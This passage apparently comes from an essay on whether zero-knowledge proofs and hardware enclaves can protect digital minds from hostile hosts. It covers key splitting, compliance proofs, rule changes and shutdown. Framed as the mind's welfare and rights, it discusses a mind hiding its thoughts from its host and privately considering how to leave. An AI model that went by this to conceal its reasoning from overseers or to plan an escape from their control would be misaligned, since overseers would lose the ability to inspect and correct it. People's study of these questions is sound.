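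P(I) = P(F) P(I | F) + P(H) P(I | H)

Suppose a friendly host never interferes, a hostile one interferes 90 percent of the time, and the chance that the host is hostile is 1 percent. The overall chance of interference is then 0.9 percent. Pettit also wants the 90 percent to be low. Choosing a host that is more likely to be friendly lowers the 1 percent, but lowering the 90 percent takes a check on the host.

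Splitting the key is one such check. Suppose that three of five custodians must cooperate to read a sealed state, and one of them has turned hostile. If each of the other four has an independent 10 percent chance of joining in, the chance that at least two do so is about 5 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a war or a change of government could make several custodians hostile at once.

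The two views diverge further over time. A 1 percent chance each year that a host turns hostile becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions occurred at historical rates but on digital timescales, a human lifetime would contain implausibly many. If politics stayed slow, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would be safer, because it would live through 80 subjective years in about a month.

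A keeper that turns hostile already has the hardware, the sealed state and any records it saved while relations were good. It also has unlimited time to attack the chip. Sealing therefore delays the keeper only until the chip's protections fail, and no one can promise that they will last a century.

The proofs themselves can stay private for longer. Cryptographers can build commitments that hide a value even from someone with unlimited computing power, because any value could have produced the same commitment with some choice of random number. However, a prover with that much power could later claim to have committed to a different value. A mind can accept this weakness because cheating has to be impossible only until the verifier has checked the proof, whereas the mind's thoughts have to stay secret permanently. Some proof systems extend this lasting secrecy to everything the verifier receives.

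How much a hostile keeper can learn about the mind's past depends on which records the mind had to keep. If the verifier may ask for old records at any time, whoever seizes the building may get them too. If the mind deleted its trace after each hourly proof, the keeper would find its current state, including everything it remembers, but not the thoughts it had forgotten.

### Rules that a keeper can rewrite

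The best argument that zero knowledge is worthless under physical control is that whoever can switch a mind off may also be able to choose the rule it must obey. The toy mind has to prove that its distress never rises above 80. A host could lower that limit to 55 tomorrow and threaten to switch the mind off unless it proves that it complies. A more complex mind might have to prove that it had never considered moving to another host. The host would learn only that the mind had complied, but it would still get the compliance it wanted.

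Without compliance proofs, a host that couldn't read a mind's thoughts would find it hard to punish the mind for them. The proofs are meant to keep thoughts private, but they let the host penalize a thought without seeing it. That is interference on Pettit's definition, even though on the access theory the mind loses no privacy beyond the verdict. The secrecy would not last, because the host could work out the toy mind's distress by repeatedly changing the limit.

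The same worry arises with a legitimate regulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a community whose public rules cover the tiniest details of its members' lives. Nobody there is subject to arbitrary power, but most people wouldn't want to live there. Compliance proofs could let a government regulate thinking in similar detail.

### What secrecy still protects

The best argument that zero knowledge does not collapse into physical control is that reading a digital mind gives someone more power than being able to halt it. Unlike a human's diary, a digital mind's complete state gives its reader everything needed to run the mind, except perhaps the hardware and a generic emulator. The reader could make a thousand copies and alter or torture them, and the original might never find out. A keeper who can halt the mind but not read it also has a terrible power, but can only suspend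 or end one life.

Zero knowledge also limits how many parties could run the mind. A mind may have one host and many verifiers, including regulators, foreign governments and anyone who wants to trade with it. If each verifier needed the full trace to check compliance, each could reconstruct the mind. Proofs let them check compliance without learning enough to run it. The enclave still has to protect the mind from its host, but the proofs remove one reason to open the enclave.

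Secrecy also preserves some freedom of thought, provided that nobody can change the rule alone. A host that sees only the mind's behaviour and the verdict of one fixed rule can punish what the mind does, but it can't target a private opinion. The mind could praise its host while privately considering how to leave. Requiring the three signatures suggested earlier for software updates could also prevent anyone from changing the rule alone, though the host could still switch off a mind that refused to sign.

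The law might be able to deal with the threat of a host stopping a mind, because stopping a mind is much harder to hide than reading its state. A stopped mind publishes no proofs, so if proofs were due hourly, outsiders would notice within the hour. The host could blame a hardware failure, and an investigator would have to establish whether one had occurred. If someone secretly read the mind's state, the proofs would still arrive on time, and the matter might never reach a court.
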